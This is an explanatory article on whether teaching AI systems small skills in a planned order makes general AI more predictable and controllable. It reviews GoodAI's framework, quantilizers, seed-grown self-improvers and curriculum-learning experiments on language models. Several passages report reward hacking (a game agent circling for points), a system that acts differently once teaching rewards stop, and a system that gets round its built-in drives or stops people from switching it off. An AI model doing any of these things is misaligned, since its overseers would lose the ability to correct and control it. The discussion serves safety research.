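# Teaching AI small skills step by step: does it make general AI more predictable and controllable?

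## What is a gradual curriculum of small skills?

A gradual curriculum of small skills is a way of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which a teacher breaks a broad ability into many narrow skills and teaches them in a planned order, so that each new skill can build on earlier ones. Schools teach arithmetic in much the same way, with counting before addition and addition before multiplication. Several researchers have proposed using this method to build general AI, a system that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. They mainly hoped that the system would learn faster. Some also hoped that people could better predict and correct its behaviour, since it would tend to meet new problems with skills its teachers already knew. These two hopes need separate evidence, because a system could learn faster without becoming easier to predict.

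One example comes from GoodAI, a Prague research company founded by the video-game developer Marek Rosa. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) imagine a newborn child who has to get to the airport. The child could try so many movements in so many situations that it is very unlikely to succeed by trial and error. A child who has first learned to crawl, then to walk and open doors, has much less left to work out. The parents can teach walking without having the airport in mind, because the skill is also useful for other goals, such as working as a dentist.

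Walking and opening doors are skills in this example. A skill is a reusable ability that solves one kind of subproblem, such as getting through a door or, for a computer program, inserting an item into a list. Rosa and Feyereisl use the word more loosely in their framework, for any assumption about a problem that narrows the search for a solution, and they accept "heuristic", "shortcut" and "trick" as synonyms. By that definition, almost anything a system learns counts as a skill, so it is hard to say which skills a teacher has taught. *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a companion paper by Rosa and Feyereisl, defines a skill as an agent's ability to complete a task, which can be tested by giving the agent the task.

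A curriculum is the planned sequence of training tasks or examples, usually from easy to hard. It can leave the order of some skills open. A child has to learn to walk before making the trip to the airport, but can learn to walk and to talk in either order. Gradual learning means that new skills build on skills already learned, and guided learning means that a teacher chooses what comes next. The two often go together, but learning can be gradual without being guided, as when a toddler alone in a playroom progresses from crawling to walking, or guided without being gradual, as when a teacher drills a pupil in a fixed series of unrelated subjects.

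The combination might help because it leaves the child far fewer sequences to try. If the trip takes twelve moves and the child can choose among ten at each step, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences. If a teacher splits the trip into four skills of three moves each and confirms each skill separately, the child has at most 4 × 10³ = 4,000 short sequences to try, and then 4⁴ = 256 ways of filling four slots with the four skills. This reduction depends on the teacher having found skills that do lead to the airport, and on the child keeping each skill while learning the next.

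### How a neural network learns

Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. In training, an algorithm compares the network's output with what was wanted and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces. Networks can therefore build complex features from simple ones without anyone planning the steps.

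Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" that has learned many facts and patterns.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might use radiological images, while a company building an assistant would use good answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so it modifies abilities the model already has.

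Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces worked examples with trial and reward. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The score may reflect human preferences, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is correct. The airport problem is most severe in RL. If the model is rewarded only for reaching the departure gate, a beginner never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from.

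### From the child machine to the School for AI

The idea of educating a machine is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty workers would need fifty years to write a program by hand that imitated an adult mind. He suggested instead writing a "child programme" that imitated a child's mind, and then educating it. An experimenter would try one child machine after another to see which learned best. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but a pupil taught only this way receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so the machine would also need a language in which to take orders.

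Turing expected that a machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aimed for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing's proposal to educate a machine therefore gave up some knowledge of the mechanism from the start, and familiarity with the pupil partly compensated for this.

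*Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) criticised researchers for typically releasing a learning system straight into its target task, as if confining children to a library and hoping they would work out how to read. It listed nine kinds of help a tutor can give: extra rewards for good moves, decomposition, simplification, choice of situations, taking over the learner's controls, demonstration, coaching, explanation and cooperation. Decomposition and simplification are closest to a curriculum of small skills. Decomposition means practising one part of the task at a time, while simplification means practising an easy version of the whole task, such as a maze on a smaller grid. A learner that generalises well might manage the full task after practising only the easy version, but not after practising only one part.

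Bieger and colleagues tried most of these techniques on Q-learning, a simple form of RL in which a program keeps a table of how good each action looks in each situation. One of their tasks combined a navigation problem with a small sliding puzzle, and the program mastered the combined task in fewer steps when it first trained on each half separately. They warned against treating this as a general result, since they had picked cases where tutoring helped. They also described three possible problems. The halves may not work together when combined, because values learned for the first half become wrong if what follows it is worth more or less than the practice reward. A chess pupil rewarded for captures may pass up a certain win to take more pieces. And a human tutor is so much slower than a simulated learner that training may take longer even if it needs fewer steps.

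*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) turns the idea into a detailed lesson plan. It describes a "kindergarten" made entirely of text, with a Learner, a scripted Teacher that sets tasks and gives rewards of plus or minus one, and an Environment that responds to commands. The Learner begins by repeating characters and words. It then earns rewards for issuing commands such as "I move" and "I look", and later only for commands that have the intended effect, so walking into a wall no longer counts. Next, the Teacher names combinations of skills, such as "find an apple" for moving and looking until an apple appears, and "get an apple" for finding one and picking it up. Later levels require skills from earlier ones, but the Learner may take the tasks within a level in any order. Mikolov and colleagues expected a snowball effect, with later, harder tasks needing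 much less coaching.

One of their guiding principles was to make the machine's behaviour as interpretable to people as possible. The apple lesson shows how much care this takes even in a toy world. If the Learner moves and looks twice, sees an apple and receives its reward, "find an apple" could just as well mean "move and look twice", so the Teacher has to vary the length of the search to rule this out. The roadmap was only a design, and they had not trained a Learner. They thought the methods of the time could not store skills in long-term memory and combine them, and they hoped the kindergarten would push researchers to invent some that could.

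GoodAI published its framework a year later, in November 2016, and it remains the fullest version of the proposal. Rosa and Feyereisl distinguish intrinsic skills, which programmers build in, from learned skills, which the system acquires by solving tasks, and they lay out development in five stages:

- Stage 0 is the time before anyone has written code.
- At Stage 1 the system has learned nothing but has some very general intrinsic skills, including the capacity to acquire and reuse further ones.
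- At Stage 2 it learns simple general skills, such as basic language and how its world works, by copying the teacher and correcting itself from an error signal. It explores little on its own. Specific facts, such as the capital of the Czech Republic, can wait.
- At Stage 3 it learns complex and specialised skills. Instructions and feedback now mostly arrive through language, and the system uses what it already knows to explore.
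- At Stage 4 it has human-level general ability that people can direct toward any goal. It goes on improving itself, eventually past the human level.

The teachers' control over what the system learns is greatest at Stage 2 and declines after that. By the time the system can do anything very powerful, it is choosing a good part of its own lessons, so the list of skills its teachers taught it no longer matches the skills it has.

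The School for AI was meant to put the learned part of this plan into practice. Rosa (2016) announced its release in December 2016 as a training and testing environment inside Brain Simulator, GoodAI's software for building AI designs. Each learning task teaches or tests ideally one new skill, and a collection of tasks makes up a curriculum. The *School for AI* documentation lists two two-dimensional worlds and a basic three-dimensional one, and a single curriculum could train the same system across several of them. Developers would watch how the system performed and then revise the lessons, the built-in skills or both. In 2017 GoodAI ran a public contest in gradual learning, described in *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017).

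The framework names three criteria for a good curriculum. It should bring the system as quickly as possible to a state from which it can learn on its own, be no more complex than necessary, and keep the number of hard-coded skills small. The web page for GoodAI's *School for AI* replaces the second criterion with the effort of creating the curriculum, and adds that no curriculum can be best for every purpose. All of these criteria concern speed and economy rather than predictability. Elsewhere in the framework, Rosa and Feyereisl argue that a system with taught skills would be less likely to invent harmful behaviour, though they admit that it might also miss better solutions. A designer could therefore meet all the criteria without learning whether this safety argument holds.

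### How developers train large models today

Large language models are trained in a different order. Their developers first pretrain them on a vast and varied body of text, and only then concentrate on particular abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the public knows little about how companies train the most advanced models. The clearest accounts therefore come from groups that release everything.

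One of them, the Allen Institute for AI, describes a "data curriculum" for its models of 7 and 32 billion weights in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code gives the models general ability. A second stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens of selected material to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the models for later stages. A third stage teaches them to handle long documents. They then go through fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL with answers that a program can check. For the 32-billion-weight model, pretraining took about 45 days, midtraining a day and a half, and the later fine-tuning and RL about nine days.

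Midtraining is the stage that most resembles a school. To choose the data, Ettinger and colleagues typically mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained briefly on the mixture and compared the result with training on web text alone. They based two of their own datasets on a list of seven thinking skills, including backtracking, managing goals and evaluating one's own work. Such a list would have been familiar to GoodAI's teachers. But these datasets made up less than one per cent of the midtraining material, and they were mixed with the rest of it rather than arranged as lessons that built on one another.

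Other developers use "curriculum" for an ordering by data quality and document length, which has even less to do with skills. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of training on 10 trillion tokens, a second on the best trillion of them, and a third that raises the quality threshold again and adds very long documents. Average test scores fell slightly in the third stage, and the developers made up for the drop by merging four intermediate versions of the model.

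*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now include midtraining. The paper's reason is similar to Rosa and Feyereisl's, that the next step is too far from the last one. Ordinary pretraining contains almost no examples of a model acting as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps, and very long fine-tuning can leave the model less able to benefit from RL. The paper's midtraining stage bridges the gap with material from real software projects and a small share of agent records.

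*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, separates abilities further. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, midtrained it on about 1.9 trillion more, and then used RL to train five specialist copies, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. It then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned it on the gaps found in testing. The specialists learned broad domains in parallel, and none was built from another. The team's smaller models did include one step of gradual learning. Their coding specialist started from a version already trained in mathematics, which worked better than starting from the midtrained model.

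The difference from GoodAI's plan matters most for predictability. At GoodAI's Stage 2, the teachers would know what the system could do because they had taught it nearly all of it, one task at a time. A pretrained model already has many abilities that nobody has listed before deliberate teaching begins, and developers discover them by testing. A curriculum that starts at this point can add skills its designers know well, but it can't ensure that the model will use them instead of something it learned earlier from the web.

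## Why would small taught skills make an AI system more predictable?

In GoodAI's safety argument, Rosa and Feyereisl expect a system given a new goal to try the skills it already has before it looks for new behaviour, because using a known skill takes much less effort than discovering one. Similarly, a child who needs to get to the airport will probably walk, since learning to fly would be far harder, and perhaps impossible. The parents taught the child to walk, so they have some idea of how the trip will go.

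Rosa and Feyereisl contrast this with training a system to maximise a single score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the race, it maximised its score by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly. Nobody had taught it to circle, and it found this behaviour because only the score guided its search.

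The strongest version of the argument is that teaching changes where a system starts its search for a solution. A program that can already steer, overtake and follow a course will try combinations of those skills first, and if one works well enough, it can stop searching. Teachers also don't have to specify the system's final goal at the start, and a mistake in that goal would do the most damage. A badly designed lesson spoils one skill, and teachers may notice before other skills depend on it.

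The argument depends largely on the system stopping when a familiar combination works "well enough". A system that keeps searching for a higher score will eventually run out of familiar combinations and try something else. Rosa and Feyereisl write only that teaching could reduce the chances of a harmful strategy.

### The comparison with quantilizers

Rosa and Feyereisl support this claim with a footnote citing work on quantilizers by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked ones that together hold, say, 10 per cent of the probability, and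 picks one of them at random.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, uses the example of an AI system that has to cure cancer. If the scoring rule is badly written, the highest-scoring plan might be to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease. People would almost never do this, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would rarely do it either.

A quantilizer that keeps a tenth of the base distribution's probability and rescales it to add up to one makes each remaining action ten times as likely. In general, a quantilizer that keeps a share q takes action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's probability in the base distribution. If people would do something disastrous once in a million times, a quantilizer using the top 10 per cent would do it at most once in 100,000 times, and one using the top 1 per cent at most once in 10,000. The expected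 harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/q.

Carey shows that this guarantee holds only if there is an upper limit on the benefits that the score leaves out, though disasters can be arbitrarily bad. Without that limit, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution and scores that left out part of what the designer wanted. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program that maximised this score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with a very small q, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from staying close to human behaviour.

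A curriculum could act as a base distribution, since it makes some behaviours ordinary and leaves others rare. But the quantilizer's limit comes from its rule for choosing, while a taught system only tends to reuse its skills, and Rosa and Feyereisl give no figure to replace q. The limit also weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks four skills in a row, each from the top 10 per cent, a harmful sequence can become up to 10⁴ = 10,000 times as likely as in the base distribution.

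Quantilizers are also hard to build. One can approximate the rule by drawing ten actions from the base distribution and taking the best. This keeps the tenfold limit, but the base distribution must already be safe. One contributor to a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Growing a system from a seed

Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar position by asking how people could trust a system that rewrites its own code. One approach is to require a mathematical proof that each change is safe. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)* lists three difficulties. Proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, causes such a system to lose trust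 in its successors. And finding a change worth proving takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) adds that a system might perfect itself in pursuit of a goal that its designers got wrong.

One proposal is to grow the system from a seed, a small amount of code written by its designers, while teachers educate and test it. The system adds knowledge in very small pieces called granules. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) requires every change to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. A new piece has little influence at first. It gains more if experience supports it, and otherwise the system drops it.

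Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in an earlier report with the same title, describe a working system of this kind called AERA. When one of its predictions fails, or it unexpectedly achieves a goal, AERA builds small models of what might have caused the result. These models start with a low reliability rating, so they barely affect AERA's behaviour until evidence for them builds up. AERA can't rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations.

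In one experiment, AERA watched people interview each other about recycling for about 20 hours, or roughly 8,000 turns of conversation. It could then play either role without error. It had seen interviewers interrupt near the end, when time was running out. When a person deliberately dawdled over the first questions, which AERA had never seen happen, it interrupted because it predicted the interview would run over. This is the kind of reuse GoodAI hoped for. But AERA learned by watching whole interviews, so the experiment isn't evidence for teaching in small steps.

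AERA's small changes did not make it fully predictable. Nivel and colleagues expect it to act differently when the same situation comes up again, because it may have learned something in between. Outsiders can't control it directly and can only give it instructions, which it weighs against its existing knowledge.

Steunebrink therefore puts much of the responsibility on the teachers. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) describes Steunebrink's plan for a teaching method that would determine what to teach, in what order, and how to test the system's understanding. Depending on the results, the teachers would move on, repeat the lesson or rethink their approach while the stakes were still low. Steunebrink also proposes repeated "pressure tests" of whether the system keeps to its constraints when this is difficult. The teachers have to finish before a "deadline of control", the point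 at which the system could stop people from switching it off.

The tests are hard to interpret. Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink (2017), in *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, want them to show that a learner has understood a concept, so that people can trust it to use the concept correctly later. They point out that a learner may do badly because it lacks the skill, misunderstood the instruction or did not care about doing well. Each problem needs a different remedy, and more practice helps only with the first.

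Developers of self-improving agents now use parts of this approach. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that modifies itself, tests the changes and keeps an archive of different versions. The survey calls for tests on tasks held back from training, checks for lost abilities, and a way to undo changes. Growing Harness, a system described in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), makes small edits to the code around a model and reverses those that lower its success on held-back tasks. Such checks can show that performance has fallen, but Steunebrink also wanted to know whether a system understands its constraints, which is much harder to score.

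### Four kinds of predictability and control

People who call a system "more predictable and controllable" may mean any of four things:

- Foreseeing abilities means knowing what a system can and cannot do before giving it a task.
- Foreseeing behaviour means knowing which of its abilities it will use. A locksmith visiting a friend could pick the lock, but the friend expects a ring at the door.
- Inspecting a skill means finding it inside the system and seeing how it works, as a programmer can read one function in a program.
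- Correcting a skill means changing or removing it without damaging the others.

GoodAI's argument is mainly about predicting behaviour, while Steunebrink's approach helps more with correcting it. AERA shows that people can have one without the other, since its changes are small and reversible but its next action may still surprise them. A school examination differs from both, since it can show that a pupil is able to do long division without showing how the pupil does it or whether the pupil will do it at home.

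### What the argument assumes

For the argument to work, seven premises have to hold:

1. Tasks split into skills. Getting to the airport divides fairly well into walking, opening doors and reading signs. It's less clear what the parts of tact or good judgement would be.
2. Teachers can teach the skills in order, with each one building on those before it.
3. Skills last. If learning to run ruins the child's walking, the teachers' list of skills is out of date.
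4. Skills combine. A system that can move and can look must also be able to move and look until it finds an apple.
5. The system meets new goals by reusing its skills, even when it could invent something else.
6. Teaching a skill teaches little else. A learner may pick up an unintended rule from the same lesson, and the teachers will not have it on their list.
7. Tests of the parts inform people about the whole. Two skills that are safe separately may be dangerous together, such as lighting a fire and opening a gas valve.

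The first four premises are mostly about whether the method can produce a capable system. The other three matter more for safety, and a curriculum could teach well even if all three were false. The argument needs all seven premises, so it is less secure than any one of them. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

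Even all seven together would not let people inspect and correct skills unless each skill also occupied a part of the system that people could find and change. Separate lessons don't ensure this, because a neural network may spread what it learns from one lesson over weights it also uses for others.

### Counting the plans

Small taught skills could make an AI system more predictable by reducing the number of plans it can choose from. Suppose a warehouse robot can move one square north, south, east or west, and a job takes twelve moves. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences of moves. Suppose the robot is then taught six skills of three moves each: a straight run in each direction and two ways of getting round a shelf. A twelve-move job takes four skills, so the robot has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible plans, about one for every 13,000 of the original sequences.

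As on the trip to the airport, the learner has much less to search. A robot with the right skills needs at most 1,296 attempts to find the one sequence that earns the reward. Learning the six skills adds at most 6 × 64 = 384 attempts, because each skill is one of only 4³ = 64 patterns of three moves.

An inspector benefits for the same reason. At one a second, checking all the original sequences would take 194 days without a break, while checking the plans would take less than 22 minutes. If problems arise only within a skill or where one skill follows another, the inspector has to check only six skills and 36 ordered pairs. But if a problem depends on the whole plan, such as a battery that runs out after four long runs, the inspector has to check all 1,296 plans. Correcting a fault is also simple in this example. If the teachers remove one faulty skill, 5⁴ = 625 plans remain, and none of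 them uses it.

This advantage disappears in longer jobs. A job of 60 moves has room for 20 skills, which gives 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible plans. Nobody can check that many, so the teachers would have to build larger skills from the smaller ones and test those too.

The guarantee fails if the robot can still choose single moves, because all 16,777,216 sequences are possible again, whatever skills it has learned. A strong habit of using taught skills makes most of these sequences unlikely but doesn't rule them out. If the robot uses a taught skill for 99 per cent of its choices and improvises the rest, it will improvise at least once in about 4 per cent of its four-choice jobs (1 − 0.99⁴). These may well be unusual jobs where its skills work badly, and the inspector would have the least information about them.

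The same problem exists for current coding agents. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-improvement is predictable and levels off if the set of things an agent can reach stays fixed, but may run away if that set keeps growing. An agent that gets stuck on a failing test, for example, might write itself a new debugging tool. A coding agent's single moves are commands, such as running a Python program. The agent that comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, can run such commands by default, so it can also write new tools.

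Teaching the robot skills shortened its list of plans to 1,296, but it still needs a safe way to choose between them. Suppose the fastest plan takes it through an area where people are working, and the score counts only speed. A maximiser will choose that plan every time. If all plans are equally likely in the base distribution, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10 per cent will choose it about once in 130 jobs.

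### GoodAI's objections to its own plan

Rosa and Feyereisl critically review their own proposal, and three of their objections bear on safety. One is that a taught habit can hide a better solution. The child learns to walk because the parents don't know how to fly, and may then walk every time, even if flying is possible and more efficient. This limitation comes with predictability, because the habit that keeps the child from discovering a harmful strategy also keeps it from discovering a better one. The warehouse robot knows six of the 64 patterns of three moves, and it won't find the best route if that route needs one of the other 58. Its owners would then have a reason to let it choose single moves again, but they would lose the guarantee by doing so.

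They also worry that the system may need more supervision than people can provide. Elsewhere in the framework, they suggest that it will need thousands or millions of learned skills for a particular domain. If each skill took an hour to design and test, a million would take one teacher about 500 working years. This limits how much of the system's behaviour the argument can cover. If the teachers fall behind, the system will have to fill the gaps with skills that nobody chose or tested. The teachers could use programs to write the lessons, but they would then know less about what the system had learned.

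The most serious objection is about what happens after teaching ends. GoodAI's plan eventually removes the teacher's reward, and Rosa and Feyereisl admit that nothing guarantees the system will keep working as expected. It might "descend into chaos", or become unable to solve any meaningful task. The safety argument is about this period, when users set the goals and no teacher rewards each step. Tests during the lessons show how the system behaves while good behaviour earns a reward, and it may behave differently afterwards. Rosa and Feyereisl are mainly worried about a breakdown, which people would notice. If the system stayed competent but used its skills for some other purpose, people might not notice until it had done harm.

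Steunebrink's approach partly addresses this problem by building in drives that the system cannot delete, so it doesn't depend entirely on a teacher's reward. But *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* accepts that careful programming can't stop a system from getting round its drives in more sophisticated ways, such as altering its own hardware. The paper relies on tests to find out beforehand whether the system understands its constraints and has come to value them.

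## Does the order of training examples matter?

A curriculum of small skills determines both which examples a system is trained on and their order. To test whether the order matters by itself, researchers train copies of a system on the same examples in different orders. If the copies trained in the curriculum's order learn no better than those trained in a random order, any benefit of the curriculum must come from its choice of examples.

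### How researchers compare orders

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a common procedure with three parts. A scoring function rates each example's difficulty. A sorting rule arranges the examples from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. A pacing function sets how many of the sorted examples the system can draw on at each point in training.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, and the pacing function increases the share available for training at a steady rate, from 20 per cent at the start to 100 per cent when training is 80 per cent complete. The network first trains on the 200 easiest photographs. When training is 40 per cent complete, it can draw on the 600 easiest, and for the last 20 per cent of training it can draw on all 1,000.

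The difficulty score often comes from another network. Researchers can train one in the ordinary way and record its remaining error on each photograph, or how many passes through the data it needs before it classifies the photograph correctly and keeps doing so. They can also train many networks on random parts of the data and count how often the networks that didn't train on a photograph classify it correctly. Wu and colleagues found that the three methods largely agree about which photographs are hard. For text, researchers often use measures that need less computation, such as document length or vocabulary variety.

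The reversed order tests whether direction matters. If hard-to-easy training works just as well, the benefit doesn't come from building up gradually from easy examples. The random order tests the effect of pacing, because the network still starts with a few examples and gets more over time, but their difficulty is mixed. In ordinary training, by contrast, the network can draw on the whole collection from the start.

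Even with these controls, pacing changes how often a network trains on each example. The 200 easiest photographs are available throughout, so they come up more often than the hardest ones. Large language models mostly avoid this problem because they usually train on each document only once, so sorting changes only a document's position.

### Starting small

The idea that order matters comes in large part from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), he trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep some memory of the earlier words. The sentences contained relative clauses, so a network had to connect a verb with a subject several words back, as in "the dog that the cats chase runs". The networks failed to learn the task when they had a full memory from the start, and succeeded only when their memory was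 severely limited at first and gradually grew.

The limited memory acted as a kind of curriculum, because at first the network could use only short stretches of language. Elman's earlier *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small* reported that presenting the sentences incrementally also worked. Elman concluded that limited memory might help a child learn a language, and might even be necessary.

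Rohde and Plaut (1997) reported the opposite in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, where their recurrent networks learned artificial languages resembling natural ones without starting on simplified sentences. They pursued the question in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), which connects it to a long dispute about whether children need inborn knowledge of grammar. The disagreement also shows a weakness in Elman's kind of evidence, because a network's failure on shuffled sentences looks the same whether shuffling made the task too hard or the experimenter chose poor training settings.

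Wu and colleagues trace the procedure with scores and pacing to a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In that paper, training on hard examples first did worse than training on easy examples first or ordinary training. Other groups later found tasks where starting with hard examples worked as well as starting with easy ones, or better. By 2020, no ordering method had improved results consistently across different kinds of task.

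### Thousands of image classifiers

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether order matters. They combined 180 pacing functions with the three orders and ran every combination three times on each of two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After the equivalent of 100 passes through the data, no combination did significantly better than ordinary training. A random order produced the best average score on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100.

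Many of the combinations beat the average ordinary run, but only because so many were tried. If 180 settings are all equally good, the luckiest will typically score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. To make the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues divided 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and compared the best group with the best curriculum. Earlier studies that compared a carefully tuned curriculum with a single ordinary run could easily have found a benefit that wasn't there.

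Easy-first training did beat ordinary training when the model made only five passes through the data, and by more when it made only one. Hard-first training did not beat ordinary training in either case. With one pass, training on a growing set of randomly chosen photographs also beat ordinary training, so part of the easy-first gain came from starting with fewer examples.

Starting with easy examples also helped when Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "lorry". At two of the four noise levels, however, the best schedules never used the mislabelled pictures. Leaving them out is a useful way to clean data, but it isn't evidence that hard examples should come later in training.

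### Sorting the text for a language model

In *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, Campos (2021) tried a variety of orders based on linguistic measures and found no compelling evidence that they improved training. A curriculum might have been expected to help more here, because pretraining a language model resembles the short, noisy experiments more than the long, clean ones. The model reads most documents once, and web text is full of errors.

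In a more recent and more encouraging study, *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion weights seven times on the same 10 billion tokens of text, once in shuffled order and once sorted by each of six difficulty scores. With five of the six scores, the sorted model was ahead for about the first 4 billion tokens. The gap then narrowed, and most of the sorted models finished level with the shuffled one or slightly above it. Sorting by variety of vocabulary worked best, with a peak score 1.8 per cent higher than the shuffled model's in 17.9 per cent fewer steps.

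In the paper's headline result, models trained with a curriculum matched the shuffled model's performance in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps. Some of those experiments also changed which text the model read, so only the lower part of the range reflects order alone. The sorted runs could have a related problem, because a model that peaks early has read only the easier part of the text, which might be better to train on in any order. To check this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled that part and trained on it again. The resulting model beat the original shuffled one but did worse than the sorted one, so the gain came partly from which text the model read and partly from its order.

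They also found a lasting effect. They trained the model that had started with vocabulary-sorted text and the one that had started with shuffled text on another 10 billion tokens each, in random order. The model with the sorted start ended up 2.6 per cent ahead.

These gains may depend on the learning rate, a setting unrelated to difficulty that controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the simplest form of training, the new weights equal the old weights minus the learning rate times the gradient, which is the direction of change calculated from the current examples. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle, but Zhang and colleagues kept it constant.

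In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of text, sorted from low to high quality instead of from easy to hard. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order clearly beat the shuffled one, but with standard schedules, most of the advantage disappeared. In one of these schedules, the learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001. Under the simple rule above, a document at the very end moves the weights only about 1/300 as far as it would have at the peak rate, so the best documents came when they had the least effect.

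Luo and colleagues found that they could recover the benefit of sorting by lowering the learning rate less, or by keeping it constant and averaging the weights of the last few saved versions of the model. Across eight benchmarks, a model trained on sorted data with a constant rate and averaging scored 50.95 per cent, against 49.94 for one trained the same way on shuffled data. But a model trained on shuffled data with a normal falling learning rate scored 50.56, so the gain over ordinary practice was only about 0.4 points. Combining averaging with a smaller drop in the learning rate raised the improvement over shuffling to 1.64 per cent.

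Other groups have found similar interactions between data order and the learning rate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of carefully chosen text in the last tenth of training, which changes the data as well as its order. This gave the best score under one learning-rate schedule and slightly lowered the score under another. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that when the learning rate falls to zero, the finished model fits text from slightly before the end of training better than text from the very end.

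*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested finished models on text from each point in their training to find where they had retained the most. Placing high-quality text at that point gave better results than placing it elsewhere. Deciding when to train a model on important material would therefore require knowing the learning-rate schedule.

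### The same phases in every order

Most of these experiments used short training runs by the standards of large models. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. They used models of 14 million to 410 million weights and compared a random order with three sorted orders, based respectively on the age at which people typically learn the words in a passage, how common the words are, and the variety of verbs. They also trained models with a billion weights, but had the resources to test only the random and verb orders at that size.

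To see whether the order changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri measured 14 properties of the weights, such as their overall size, at successive points in training. They fitted a statistical model that sorted these points into five phases. Every order went through the same phases in the same sequence, and the orders differed mainly in how long each phase lasted. The phases were fitted to the models with 14 million weights, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Five broad phases could also hide differences in which abilities appeared first.

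The sorted orders did make training steadier in small models. Elgaar and Amiri measured how much the weight changes calculated from different batches of text varied, relative to the average change. In models of up to 70 million weights, this variation was often higher with the random order. In models of up to 160 million weights, the random order also led a few patterns to dominate the output layer late in training, and the models' predictions got worse around the same time. The sorted orders largely avoided this. The differences were much smaller at 410 million weights and remained small at a billion. Today's leading models are far larger, so this benefit may not matter for them.

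Elgaar and Amiri also trained a small model in the reverse order, starting with text that had the greatest variety of verbs and ending with text that had the least. For most of training, it was less accurate than the model trained in the original order, and it didn't have that model's late advantage over random order. But its output layer finished in much better condition than that of the model trained in random order. The direction of sorting therefore mattered for accuracy, while some of the extra stability seems to come from sorting in either direction.

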